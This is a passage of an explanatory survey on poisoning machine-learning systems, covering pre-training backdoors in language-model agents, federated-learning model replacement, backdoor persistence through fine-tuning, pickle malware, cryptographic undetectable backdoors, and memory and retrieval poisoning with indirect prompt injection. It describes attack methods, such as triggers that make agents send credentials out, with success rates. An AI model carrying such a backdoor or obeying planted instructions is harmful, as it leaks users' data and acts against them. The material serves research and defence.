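|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, and in this range it survives better in larger models. The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact in ordinary prose produced the results in the table. Sample conversations showing an agent obeying the trigger reached only 3.2 per cent with the file path at 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues think the prose teaches something like a belief about what the situation requires, which later training in tool use doesn't correct.

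Their results on the number of documents are much less alarming than Souly's. A share of 0.1 per cent of this corpus is about half a million documents. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0 per cent at all three model sizes with the file path and at the two smaller sizes with the rare string. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts after 2,500 documents and 0.8 per cent after 50,000. These were single runs, and even at the full dose the three seeds for that model ranged from 3.8 to 20 per cent, so the drop from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent means little. But the consistent zeros with 250 documents suggest that Souly's figure of 250 is specific to a simple behaviour measured early.

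Other work supports a threshold that depends on the task. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a different agent backdoor, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

The effect of model size is less settled. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse, without a trigger. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two teams used different behaviours, poison and post-training, so size may not explain the difference. One possible reason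 is that a preference shows up in ordinary text, where later training can change it, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

General damage seems to follow the share of poison more closely. Halder and colleagues corrupted a fraction ε of the pre-training tokens and measured how much perplexity on clean text rose relative to a matching clean model. The rise was roughly proportional to a power of ε, though the exponent shifted with model size and length of training. They needed larger fractions than the backdoor studies to get a measurable effect. In Hu's experiments, poison at 0.1 per cent left general ability intact. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

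### Who can put data into a training set

All these researchers put the poison in the training data themselves, but an outsider has to find a way to get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this problem, described two ways.

Buying expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses is a split-view attack, because later downloaders see a different version of the page from the one the list's compilers saw. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a source such as Wikipedia just before a predictable snapshot, which keeps the edit even though a volunteer may reverse it minutes later. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuning, notes that both attacks cost little. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's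 tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open training corpus.

Wikipedia makes up a tiny share of the documents in current training data (0.067 per cent of Dolma 3, a later version of that corpus). Most of the rest comes from general web crawls, so Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, which let almost anyone add text to other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had already collected and replaced existing comments with their own text. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

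They found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed every filter. Multiplying the three gives a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data. At that rate an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. But most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker targeted only pages with comments, about 6,300 attempts would be enough, provided the sites accepted the comments and a crawler later collected the pages.

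That proviso matters because Graf and colleagues detected comment sections but did not test whether moderators or spam controls would have stopped the posts. They also found that when a model rewrites web text before training, as some developers have it do, this removes gibberish of the kind Souly's team used but preserves about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they were not a workable route for poisoning because crawlers rarely capture their content.

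### Poisoning as protest

In 2026, several groups began openly asking people to poison training data. Poison Fountain, launched in January, gives website owners links to corrupted text, mostly computer code with logical errors. Owners hide the links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect the text. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. An unnamed source told The Register, a technology news site, that the organisers work for large American AI companies. Artists object to companies training on their work without permission, and some use Nightshade, a program that subtly alters pictures so that models learn the wrong things from them.

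The most widely reported success came from a Reddit group founded the same month, which had 46,000 followers by August. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and for a while the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this to people who asked. The claim probably reached an already trained model as part of its input, because a search summary normally draws on pages the search engine has just retrieved. That would make this a case of poisoned retrieval with no training involved, although AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) presents it as a model absorbing poisoned data. Reddit took no action against the group, which a spokesperson called "clearly satire".

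None of these reports includes a measurement of a model trained on a campaign's material. Landymore wrote in January that it was unclear how many sites would join Poison Fountain and whether companies could simply filter its text out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that poisoning a commercial system takes considerably more than a misleading Wikipedia paragraph, because companies filter, clean and review their data, but gives no figures.

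Most campaigners want models to become worse for everyone, which is an availability attack. The figure of 250 documents does not apply to them, because a model that writes gibberish only after a phrase nobody types is just as useful to its customers. Hu's language models showed no general loss of ability when 0.1 per cent of their training data was poisoned. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, that share is 11 billion tokens, or about 6.5 million documents of the length Souly's team used, and all of them would have to get past the filters.

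A campaign is more likely to succeed on a subject with little other coverage, since few clean documents would contradict it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that it doesn't take many publications to influence what an AI system presents about a topic, and that companies already do much the same for their brands, calling it AI engine optimisation. According to TechRadar, models for hospitals and banks often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks, so they may be easier to poison than the chatbots the campaigners target. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems this way, but doubts that it counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

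## Model poisoning: changing the model itself

An attacker who can alter the model directly can test a change and revise it before anyone else sees it, instead of having to predict the outcome of someone else's training run. In the toy classifier, the attacker can replace the stored mean of 0 with 2.5, which moves the boundary to 6.25 without any poisoned examples.

The attacker can also add a component to the network or tamper with the code that trains it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. An attacker who manipulates that randomness can make the model worse at recognising particular classes, even with clean training data.

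### One client among many

Federated learning gives anyone who can join some power to change the model itself. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of the participants, called clients. Each selected client returns an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server averages these updates and adds the result to the model.

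Suppose ten clients are training the toy classifier together, and the current mean for class A is 0. Nine honest clients send small updates that add up to −0.2. An attacker controls the tenth and wants the mean to be 2.5. If the attacker sends +2.5, the average update is (2.5 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.23, and the boundary moves only from 5 to about 5.12. If the attacker sends +25, the average update is 2.48, the boundary moves to 6.24, and the classifier labels the point at 6 as A.

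In general, let G be the current model and X the model the attacker wants. The attacker trains X privately and submits the update

γ(X − G)

where γ is large enough to cancel the division in the server's average (10 in this example). The honest updates barely interfere when training is nearly finished, because they are small and point in different directions. An attacker who doesn't know the right value of γ can raise it each round until the backdoor starts to work.

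In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) called this attack model replacement. They tested it on an image classifier trained by 100 clients, 10 of them chosen at random by the server in each round. The backdoor made the model label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. The server changed the model less in each round than a plain average would have, so γ was 100.

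One malicious client, selected for one round, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The rate then fell gradually as honest clients continued training. An attacker who only poisoned the client's data and sent the resulting update unscaled could not install the backdoor in a single round. Over repeated rounds, model replacement with 1 per cent of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent.

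The team also attacked a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. An attacker who controlled eight of the roughly 80,000 clients could make the model suggest a word the attacker had chosen about half the time. The server picked 100 clients per round, so it would choose one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds.

The image results came from conditions that favoured the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured each backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of only three photographs, and ensured that no honest client had pictures with the backdoor feature. They expected the model to lose the backdoor faster if honest clients had similar pictures.

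Some systems protect clients' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined updates. This also hides an update scaled up 100 times, which should otherwise be easy to spot. If the server can inspect individual updates, the attacker can train X with an extra penalty for looking unusual.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these assumptions with 14 federated-learning platforms. More than half of the industrial platforms did not use secure aggregation, so their operators could look at individual updates. However, only three of the 14 listed any robust aggregation rule, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of outliers.

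Chen and colleagues also object that many published attacks let malicious clients take part far more often than random selection would. Some attacks need at least four malicious clients in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker would have to control about 70 of them to have a 99 per cent chance of placing at least four in any one round. When they repeated well-known attacks under more realistic conditions, success varied widely between datasets and from round to round. Several attacks stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy.

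Model replacement can work even if a compromised client is selected only once, so this objection applies less to it. But the backdoor must still last until somebody uses it, and Vassilev and colleagues report that most federated backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly. They add that availability attacks usually require control of a large percentage of clients.

### Backdoored models from third parties

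A company that publishes a model has full control over it only until release. Other developers often build on such models. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, created its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, another company's model. A malicious supplier might install a backdoor by training on poisoned examples before release. The developer receives only the finished weights, so checking its own training data would not reveal the backdoor.

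The developer's later training might remove the backdoor by accident. But in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, safety training did not reliably remove backdoors that researchers had trained into language models, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, ran a more recent test with software-engineering agents. Their trigger was a particular code comment, which made the agent send a credentials file to an outside server. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then fine-tuned each model on successful examples of ordinary programming work and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

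Before this training, the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases at every model size. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards for this ordinary backdoor and for a version the researchers strengthened before release.

| Parameters | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
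| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. With 100 test cases per figure, changes of one or two points aren't meaningful. Hu and colleagues saw the same stability in their largest model, which they had backdoored through its pre-training data. With the file-path trigger, 92.0 per cent of prompts produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts after fine-tuning, and this share barely changed during reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that clean tasks don't contain the trigger, so the model never loses reward for the hidden behaviour.

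To strengthen the backdoor, Zhan and colleagues worked out what a step of clean training does to it. Let L_b(w) be the loss on backdoor examples, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let g_b be its gradient, g the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data, and a the size of the training step. After one clean step, the backdoor loss is approximately

L_b(w) − a (g_b · g)

Clean training reinforces the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their product positive, and gradually removes it if they point in opposite directions. The attacker therefore trains the model before release so that L_b is low and the gradients align. Zhan's team did this without the developer's data, using other examples of the same kind of task.

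The backdoor made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at programming. The original solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in a standard benchmark, but the model with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7 per cent, even before the developer's training. Anyone who knew the original's score would probably have become suspicious.

Other recent studies also found that a backdoor lasts much longer if the attacker plans for fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the persistence of ordinary backdoors fell below 30 per cent after training on different tasks, and often to zero in larger models. Backdoors with triggers optimised for compatible gradients kept 99 to 100 per cent. But the success rate of an optimised backdoor fell to 67 per cent when the developer retrained the whole model without data from the original task.

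Attackers can also protect a backdoor by putting it in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, and the attack succeeded 79.8 per cent of the time on real-world tasks after clean fine-tuning, compared with 36.6 per cent for an earlier method. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, success fell to about 40 per cent after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was almost the same as a clean model's, so a developer could not have detected the backdoor by checking it.

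Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks in which the supplier simulates a customer's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that malicious behaviour appears only after the customer fine-tunes the model. Testing the model before fine-tuning would not expose that behaviour. These attacks are much less successful when the customer's task conflicts with the hidden behaviour.

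The fine-tuning data also matter. In *All-in-One* (2026), fine-tuning a tampered Llama model on Wikipedia text activated one dormant attack that had not been designed to respond to fine-tuning. Its success rate reached 93 per cent within 100 steps. When the same model was fine-tuned on programming examples, the rate peaked at 14 per cent and later fell to zero.

### Malware in a model file

A model file can also contain malicious code that runs on the computer that opens it. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from a software-security organisation, treats this as a risk beyond data poisoning. The attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning, and the model may still work perfectly.

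The problem comes mainly from pickle, a standard way of saving objects in Python. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the saved object, and its instructions can call almost any Python function. An attacker can therefore include a command that runs as soon as someone loads the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found files on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control of the machine.

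A safer format called SafeTensors stores only the weights, but Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 per cent of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained pickle files in March 2025. Repositories offering models only as pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions, but it failed to load at least one model in 15.4 per cent of the pickle-only repositories they sampled. Scanners instead look for known dangerous functions, but the team built two malicious files that got past two leading ones.

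Their tool, PickleBall, analyses the library that produced a model to work out which functions the file legitimately needs, then blocks the rest. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8 per cent of 252 harmless ones. None of these measures helps against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are ordinary numbers, which any safe format will store unchanged.

### Undetectable backdoors

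*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a customer's inspection of a model's weights can fail to reveal a backdoor planted by the supplier, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from one the company trained honestly. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

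The first construction works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer.

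A customer could submit inputs for years without finding one on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even with access to the weights, because finding one would require forging a signature. But reading the weights might reveal that the network contains a signature checker, so the proof of undetectability covers only customers who test the classifier by submitting inputs.

The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights, but only for particular kinds of network. The main example has one hidden layer with random weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ, which stay fixed while training sets the output weights wᵢ. The class of an input x is the sign of

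Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The company runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. It chooses each gᵢ so that its product with a secret key k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine in the sum by half a cycle and reverses its sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. For example, if the product is 3.5, a term equal to cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 3.6), or −0.81.

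To detect the backdoor, a customer would have to notice the hidden pattern in the gᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that distinguishing such numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). These problems also underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

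The theorem also implies that, even if a training algorithm produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a malicious trainer could produce a backdoored version in which every input has an adversarial example close by. Any efficient test that the honest classifier passed would almost always pass the backdoored one too, because a test that distinguished them would detect the backdoor. An ordinary search for adversarial examples would find nothing, but the holder of the key could produce them on demand.

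The result does not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor or could hide one in a large language model. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights covers networks whose hidden layer stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive further training. They did prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it, which would preserve a signature backdoor. But a developer who tried to fine-tune that network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

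A customer may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One method adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, which works if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input. Too much noise makes the classifier useless, and an attacker who knows how much noise will be added can use a larger change. Customers could also supply the random numbers used in training, but that helps only if they can verify the rest of the training.

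*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only supply labelled poison cannot get this kind of cryptographic protection. If training on labelled examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the model as well.

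Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the backdoor depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, the attacked models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the attacked models nor the defenders did better than guessing.

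The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and getting these may be the hardest part in practice. It also excludes poisoned examples whose inputs the attacker has optimised using the secret rule. The proof doesn't apply to Goldwasser's constructions because the trainer puts the secret into the network's structure or its random numbers.

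## What separates the attacks, and the cases that fall between

Poisoning produces a faulty model, whether the attacker corrupted its data or altered its weights, whereas evasion does not change the model. Most of the practical differences in the table follow from this distinction.

| | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Training data, or the model itself | An input |
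| When | Before or during training, or before a supplier hands the model over | While the model is in use |
| Access needed | A way into the data, training code, updates or stored weights | A way to get an input to the model |
| How long the effect lasts | Until later training or a replacement model removes it | While the crafted input keeps reaching the model |
| Who is harmed | Potentially everyone who uses the model | People who depend on the answer to that input |
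| Can the attacker test and retry? | Often only on a substitute model | Usually, within the service's limits |
| When the defender can notice | From the moment the poison arrives | Once the input arrives |
| Cost of repair | Finding the poison and retraining | Little for one input, but much more for the underlying weakness |

Training and deployment overlap in a system that keeps learning. A spam filter may train tonight on an email it classifies today, so the same message can be both an adversarial example and poisoned training data.

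An evader, who sends input straight to the model, usually has easier access than someone who plants text on the web and needs it to get through moderation, crawling and filtering.

Poisoning can harm anyone who uses the altered model, including people the attacker has never heard of. An adversarial example affects only those who rely on the model's answer to that one input, such as the recipient of a phishing email that a filter failed to catch. In a jailbreak, the user gets the answer they wanted and any harm falls on somebody else.

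Retrying is hardest for someone who poisons a pre-training corpus. They may wait months for the finished model, and they can't correct a document that the developer has already copied. But someone who poisons a filter that retrains every night can try again every day, and a malicious supplier can test a backdoor before release.

Poisoned examples are in the developer's files before training starts, so the defender has time to inspect them, although a well-made clean-label image is hard to detect. An adversarial example may not exist until the attacker submits it, so the defender has to catch it before the model answers or search the logs for it afterwards.

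Repairing a poisoned model means finding the poison and retraining from a point before it was introduced, which is expensive if that happened during pre-training. Blocking a known adversarial example is easy, but the attacker can make another because the weakness is still there. Removing the weakness also means changing the model, and may be harder than removing poison, because a developer who has found the poisoned examples knows what to leave out when retraining, but nobody has a list of all the inputs that a model gets wrong.

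### How long the effects last

An attacker can reuse a universal perturbation for as long as the model stays in service, and perhaps on its successor. This complicates the common claim that poisoning is persistent and evasion is not.

Some adversarial examples are physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as another person. A sticker stays on the sign after the attacker leaves, and can mislead every passing car that uses the same classifier.

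Backdoors can fade at an uneven rate under clean training. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing in the poisoned data for their language-switching backdoor. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers declined to say which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors.

Neither attack has a fixed lifespan, but they differ in what must remain for the harm to continue. A poisoned model keeps its fault even if the attacker does nothing more and every trace of the poison has disappeared from the internet. An adversarial example makes a sound model fail only while the model is receiving the crafted input, such as a camera image of an adversarial sticker.

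### Backdoors and the two kinds of access

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. To make a clean classifier misread a stop sign with a sticker, an attacker has to search for a pattern that the classifier already misreads. A backdoor attacker can use almost any sticker, because the poisoned training examples teach the model to misread signs that carry it. The attacker needs both kinds of control because the same sticker would not fool a clean model, and the poisoned model reads an unmarked sign correctly.

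Backdoor attacks typically require access to both the training data and the model's inputs, but neither is part of what makes an attack a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker can install the backdoor through the training code instead of the data. Some triggers also occur without the attacker's help. The federated-learning backdoor that relabelled cars with racing stripes worked on ordinary photographs of such cars, and Hu's file-path trigger could appear in a user's own request. An attacker who chooses such a trigger doesn't need access to the inputs, but gives up control over when the backdoor fires.

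### A shared cause in images

A backdoor combines a training-time attack with an inference-time one. Two experiments on images suggest that small perturbations work for the same reason at both stages.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exist because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker changes every input, within the perturbation budget, to make y × f(x) as small as possible.

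Suppose this average is 0.1 for some feature f. If the attacker can shift f by 0.05, the average is still at least 0.05 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift f by 0.2, the average can fall to −0.1, and the feature then indicates the wrong class on average. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, the researchers built training sets in which almost no other features did. For each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they chose a new class, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole set appeared mislabelled to a person.

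They then trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They picked each new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat, in the other. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
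| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The lowest figures, which come from the fixed rule, are the most striking, because a classifier that had learned from the visible shapes in those training pictures would label real dogs as cats. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, since the perturbations can carry a little visible information about the new class, and a follow-up study found that a classifier could gain a little accuracy from this.

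Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a model could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the word "useful". It proposes counting a feature as truly useful only if it helps under several kinds of training, whereas the original experiments tested classifiers trained on labelled images.

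Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used almost the same pictures as a poison. They trained a classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images, then turned the whole training set into adversarial examples against it, using 250 steps of projected gradient descent. Each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike Ilyas's team, they kept the original labels, so every picture still looked correctly labelled to a person. Because the classifier they attacked was already trained and stayed fixed, they also avoided the nested optimisation problem that makes poisoning hard to compute.

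A new network trained on the poisoned pictures classified 6.25 per cent of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56 per cent after clean training. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52 per cent, and the best earlier poisoning method tested lowered it to 19.85 per cent. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a version of the attack that pushed each class towards one particular wrong class cut accuracy from 66.56 to 1.45 per cent.

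The network classified 99.99 per cent of the poisoned training pictures correctly, but only about 6 per cent of their clean originals. Fowl and colleagues traced the errors to the perturbations. If a perturbation pushed dog pictures towards "cat" while the label stayed "dog", the network learned that the hidden cat features meant "dog", and then labelled real cats as dogs. Relabelling the perturbed pictures with the classes that the original classifier assigned to them raised accuracy from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent.

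The two experiments are consistent with each other. Training on a dog picture perturbed towards "cat" helps a model recognise real cats if the picture is labelled "cat", and makes it misclassify them if the picture is labelled "dog". A model that has already been trained will classify the same picture as "cat". One perturbation can therefore serve as poison if it is added before training, or as an adversarial example if it is used afterwards.

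The evidence covers only part of what people call poisoning. Dictionary spam, false claims in prose and stickers paired with false labels all work without imperceptible features. Fowl and colleagues' poison also depended on the victim having hardly any other data. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set was clean, the network reached 85.34 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30 per cent it got from the clean tenth alone. The poisoned pictures therefore added little to the network's accuracy but did not reduce it. This suits their intended use, which was to let a company publish its users' pictures in a form that scrapers could not train on.

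### Why both attacks transfer

If different models learn the same non-robust features, an attack on one should often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on pictures perturbed against a sixth model. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made against the sixth model.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* has a more general account that covers poisoning as well. Let g be the gradient of the target model's loss with respect to the input. The attacker doesn't know g, so they move the input a distance e along the gradient of a substitute model. For small changes, the target's loss rises by about

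e × ‖g‖ × r

where ‖g‖ is the size of g and r is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If e is 0.05 and ‖g‖ is 10, an attacker with full access has r = 1 and raises the loss by 0.5. With a substitute for which r is 0.3, the rise is only 0.15. For poisoning, the same formula applies if the attacker moves a training point and measures the loss of the retrained model on clean data.

A large ‖g‖ makes the target vulnerable whichever substitute the attacker uses, and a large r makes a particular substitute effective. The study identifies a third influence, which is how much the substitute's loss changes with the sample of data used to train it. If the loss changes a lot, the attacker may be exploiting a quirk of one substitute that the target doesn't share.

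The researchers tested evasion on handwritten digits and Android malware, and poisoning on digits and faces. Among models of the same type, the more complex ones had larger gradients and were generally more vulnerable to both attacks. The best substitute model for evasion was usually a simple one, while the best for poisoning was usually about as complex as the target. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool with altered digits but resisted poisoning on digits well. A model's resistance to one attack therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to the other.

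The poisoning half of that study used only availability attacks computed on fairly simple models. The researchers described efficient availability poisoning of neural networks as an open problem. Fowl's method later solved it for an attacker who can alter nearly all the data.

### Poisoned documents and memories

Many language-model systems use text stored outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who plants a passage in the collection can change the answer without changing the model's parameters.

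In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers split a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of about 100 words and added five malicious passages for each question they wanted to corrupt. The attack success rate was between 95 and 100 per cent. Five passages were enough because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns, so clean passages on other subjects don't dilute the poison the way clean data did in the toy classifier. The researchers put the malicious passages into the collection directly, so the result doesn't account for the chance that Wikipedia's editors would have removed them.

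Agents with a memory go a step further, because the system itself writes to the collection. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process in two equations. Let M be the contents of memory, τ the full record of a session, and x the user's next request. After session t, the system updates its memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

At the start of the next session, it retrieves the stored text that seems relevant:

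cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

U is the system's method of saving information, which may include extracting facts or merging entries, and ρ is its search method. The attacker alters only a tool result, such as a web page that the agent reads during one session. That page becomes part of τ, U may save some of it, and ρ may retrieve it weeks later in response to an innocent request. Neither equation includes the model's parameters, but M resembles them in that past experience changes it and it then shapes later behaviour.

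*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this attack on current assistants. The intended memory was planted in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT-5.4 with extended thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi-K2.6. A stored memory does no harm until the system retrieves it and acts on it, so the researchers also estimated how often the whole chain succeeds, from planting the memory to acting on it.

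| What the attacker wanted to change | Later request close to the attacker's subject | Later request on a distant subject |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers | 41.0–73.9% | 0.0–1.0% |
| The actions of an agent | 3.0–66.0% | 0.0–5.0% |

The ranges cover different models. The columns differ largely because of retrieval. In the tests of agents' actions, the systems retrieved the poisoned memory for 94 to 98 per cent of nearby requests and 13 to 18 per cent of distant ones. A planted memory therefore behaves rather like a backdoor triggered by a subject.

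Poisoned memory can also be just as hard to notice in ordinary testing. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) were 91 to 97 per cent accurate on clean tasks, yet without defences the poison succeeded in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Memories that stored the attacker's text intact were the most vulnerable, while those that split it into separate facts were less so. Poison that arrived through a tool or another agent did more damage than poison in a user's message.

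How easily an agent can be poisoned also depends on how it loads its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found HERMES much easier to poison than OpenClaw. HERMES copies its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, so it reloads any poisoned entry automatically.

All these figures come from researchers' tests, and some earlier ones probably overstate how well the attacks work. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that one well-known attack was tested mainly in idealised conditions. Its reported success rates were over 95 per cent for planting a memory and over 70 per cent for using it on most datasets.

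Indirect prompt injection, where the planted text contains instructions, often needs no memory. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers have used it to make assistants give false summaries, hide sources and forward private emails. An email could also instruct an assistant to send copies of that email to everyone in the user's address book. The victim is often the user, unlike in a jailbreak. A single page can affect many users, since any assistant may read it while it stays online.

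All of these can reasonably be treated as inference-time attacks, because the planted text reaches the model as part of its input and leaves the parameters unchanged. Without that text, the same model would answer properly. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly classify poisoned retrieval as indirect prompt injection.

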